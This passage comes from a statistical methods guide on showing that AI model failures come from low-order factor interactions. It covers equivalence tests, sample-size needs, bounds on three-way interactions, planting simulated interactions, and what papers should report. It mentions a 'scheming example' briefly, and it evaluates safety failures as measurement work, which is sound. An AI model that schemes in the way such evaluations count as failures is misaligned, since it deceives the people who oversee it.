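which gives about 71 failures at order one, 285 at order two, 1,140 at order three and 4,560 at order four. At a failure rate of 1%, the three-way test takes 114,000 runs. If the true ratio is 1.2 rather than exactly 1, it takes about 1,500 failures.

With fewer than about 360 failures, a three-way equivalence test at this limit cannot succeed, because the interval would be too wide even if the estimate were exactly zero. In the cancer study, for example, the 90% interval calculated from the published counts runs from 0.33 to 1.71, and no estimate with that standard error could have passed.

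To claim that every three-way interaction is negligible, a team must pass a test for each one. Because every test must pass, the team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but the chance of passing them all falls as the number of tests grows. With six factors there are 20 three-way interactions, and if every interaction is zero, the team needs about 2,300 model failures for an 80% chance of passing all 20 tests.

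*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* comes close to such a test. Its largest two-way contrast was 0.0122 nats (a unit of prediction error), or about 0.017 with a margin for noise, which is below a practical bound of 0.02. But the paper notes that a contrast of 0.012 means one design change alters the benefit of another by about 0.024 nats, which is above the bound. The interaction therefore counts as negligible if the bound applies to the contrast, but not if it applies to the change in benefit. Each two-way contrast is also aliased with a three-way one, so the estimate is the sum of the two, and a small sum could result from two larger effects with opposite signs.

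When there are too many interactions to test separately, a team can set an upper bound on the combined contribution of all interactions of one order. In the scheming example with six factors and 192 failures, each of the 20 three-way estimates has a standard error of 0.58. Suppose the squared estimates, each divided by the squared standard error, add up to 20, the average expected from noise alone. At 95% confidence, the data are still compatible with true interactions whose root mean square is as large as about 0.49 in log odds, a typical odds ratio of 1.6. With ten times as many failures, the bound on the odds ratio would fall to 1.17.

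Such a bound limits the order as a whole but not each interaction. With 192 failures, it would also allow 19 interactions to be zero and the other to have a ratio of about 9. The team should therefore report the bound with the separate intervals for each interaction, which show whether any single one could be that large.

A team can test its whole procedure, including any model selection and corrections for multiple tests, by planting interactions in simulated data. To plant a pure three-way interaction with a ratio of two, the team raises the odds of failure by 9% in the four cells that count as plus and lowers them by 8% in the other four. It then draws new failures at these rates, analyzes them as it did the real data, and repeats this many times. At a failure rate of 1% and 1,000 runs per cell, the planted effect changes the expected number of failures from 10 to 10.9 in the plus cells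 and 9.2 in the others, so almost every analysis of that size would miss it.

The planted effects must be of the order that the claim rules out. The pairwise search by Rahul and colleagues could report a three-way effect only as pairwise interactions, so finding nothing in such a search is weak evidence against three-way effects. The estimated recovery rate is also imprecise when there are few trials. If the analysis recovers 40 of 50 planted interactions, the 95% interval is 66% to 90%. Planting effects by mixing known bad transcripts into the runs, instead of changing the recorded outcomes, would also test the grader.

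### What to report

A paper that describes failures as low-order should give the following.

- The list of factors and levels, the scale of the interaction, and whether the order applies to an average over scenarios or within single ones.
- The number of failures, runs and scenarios in every cell, with the grader's error rates.
- The highest order in the statistical model, and the aliases if the design omits cells.
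- The formula for each contrast, including how it codes the levels and whether it divides the sum.
- The minimum detectable effect at each order, after any correction for multiple tests and for repeated scenarios.
- The limit for a negligible interaction, set before the data, and the interval compared with it.
- The share of planted interactions that the analysis recovered, and how the reported order changed with the number of failures.

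If the equivalence test fails or was never possible, the paper can still state what it ruled out, for example "no three-way ratio above 5 among these six factors".
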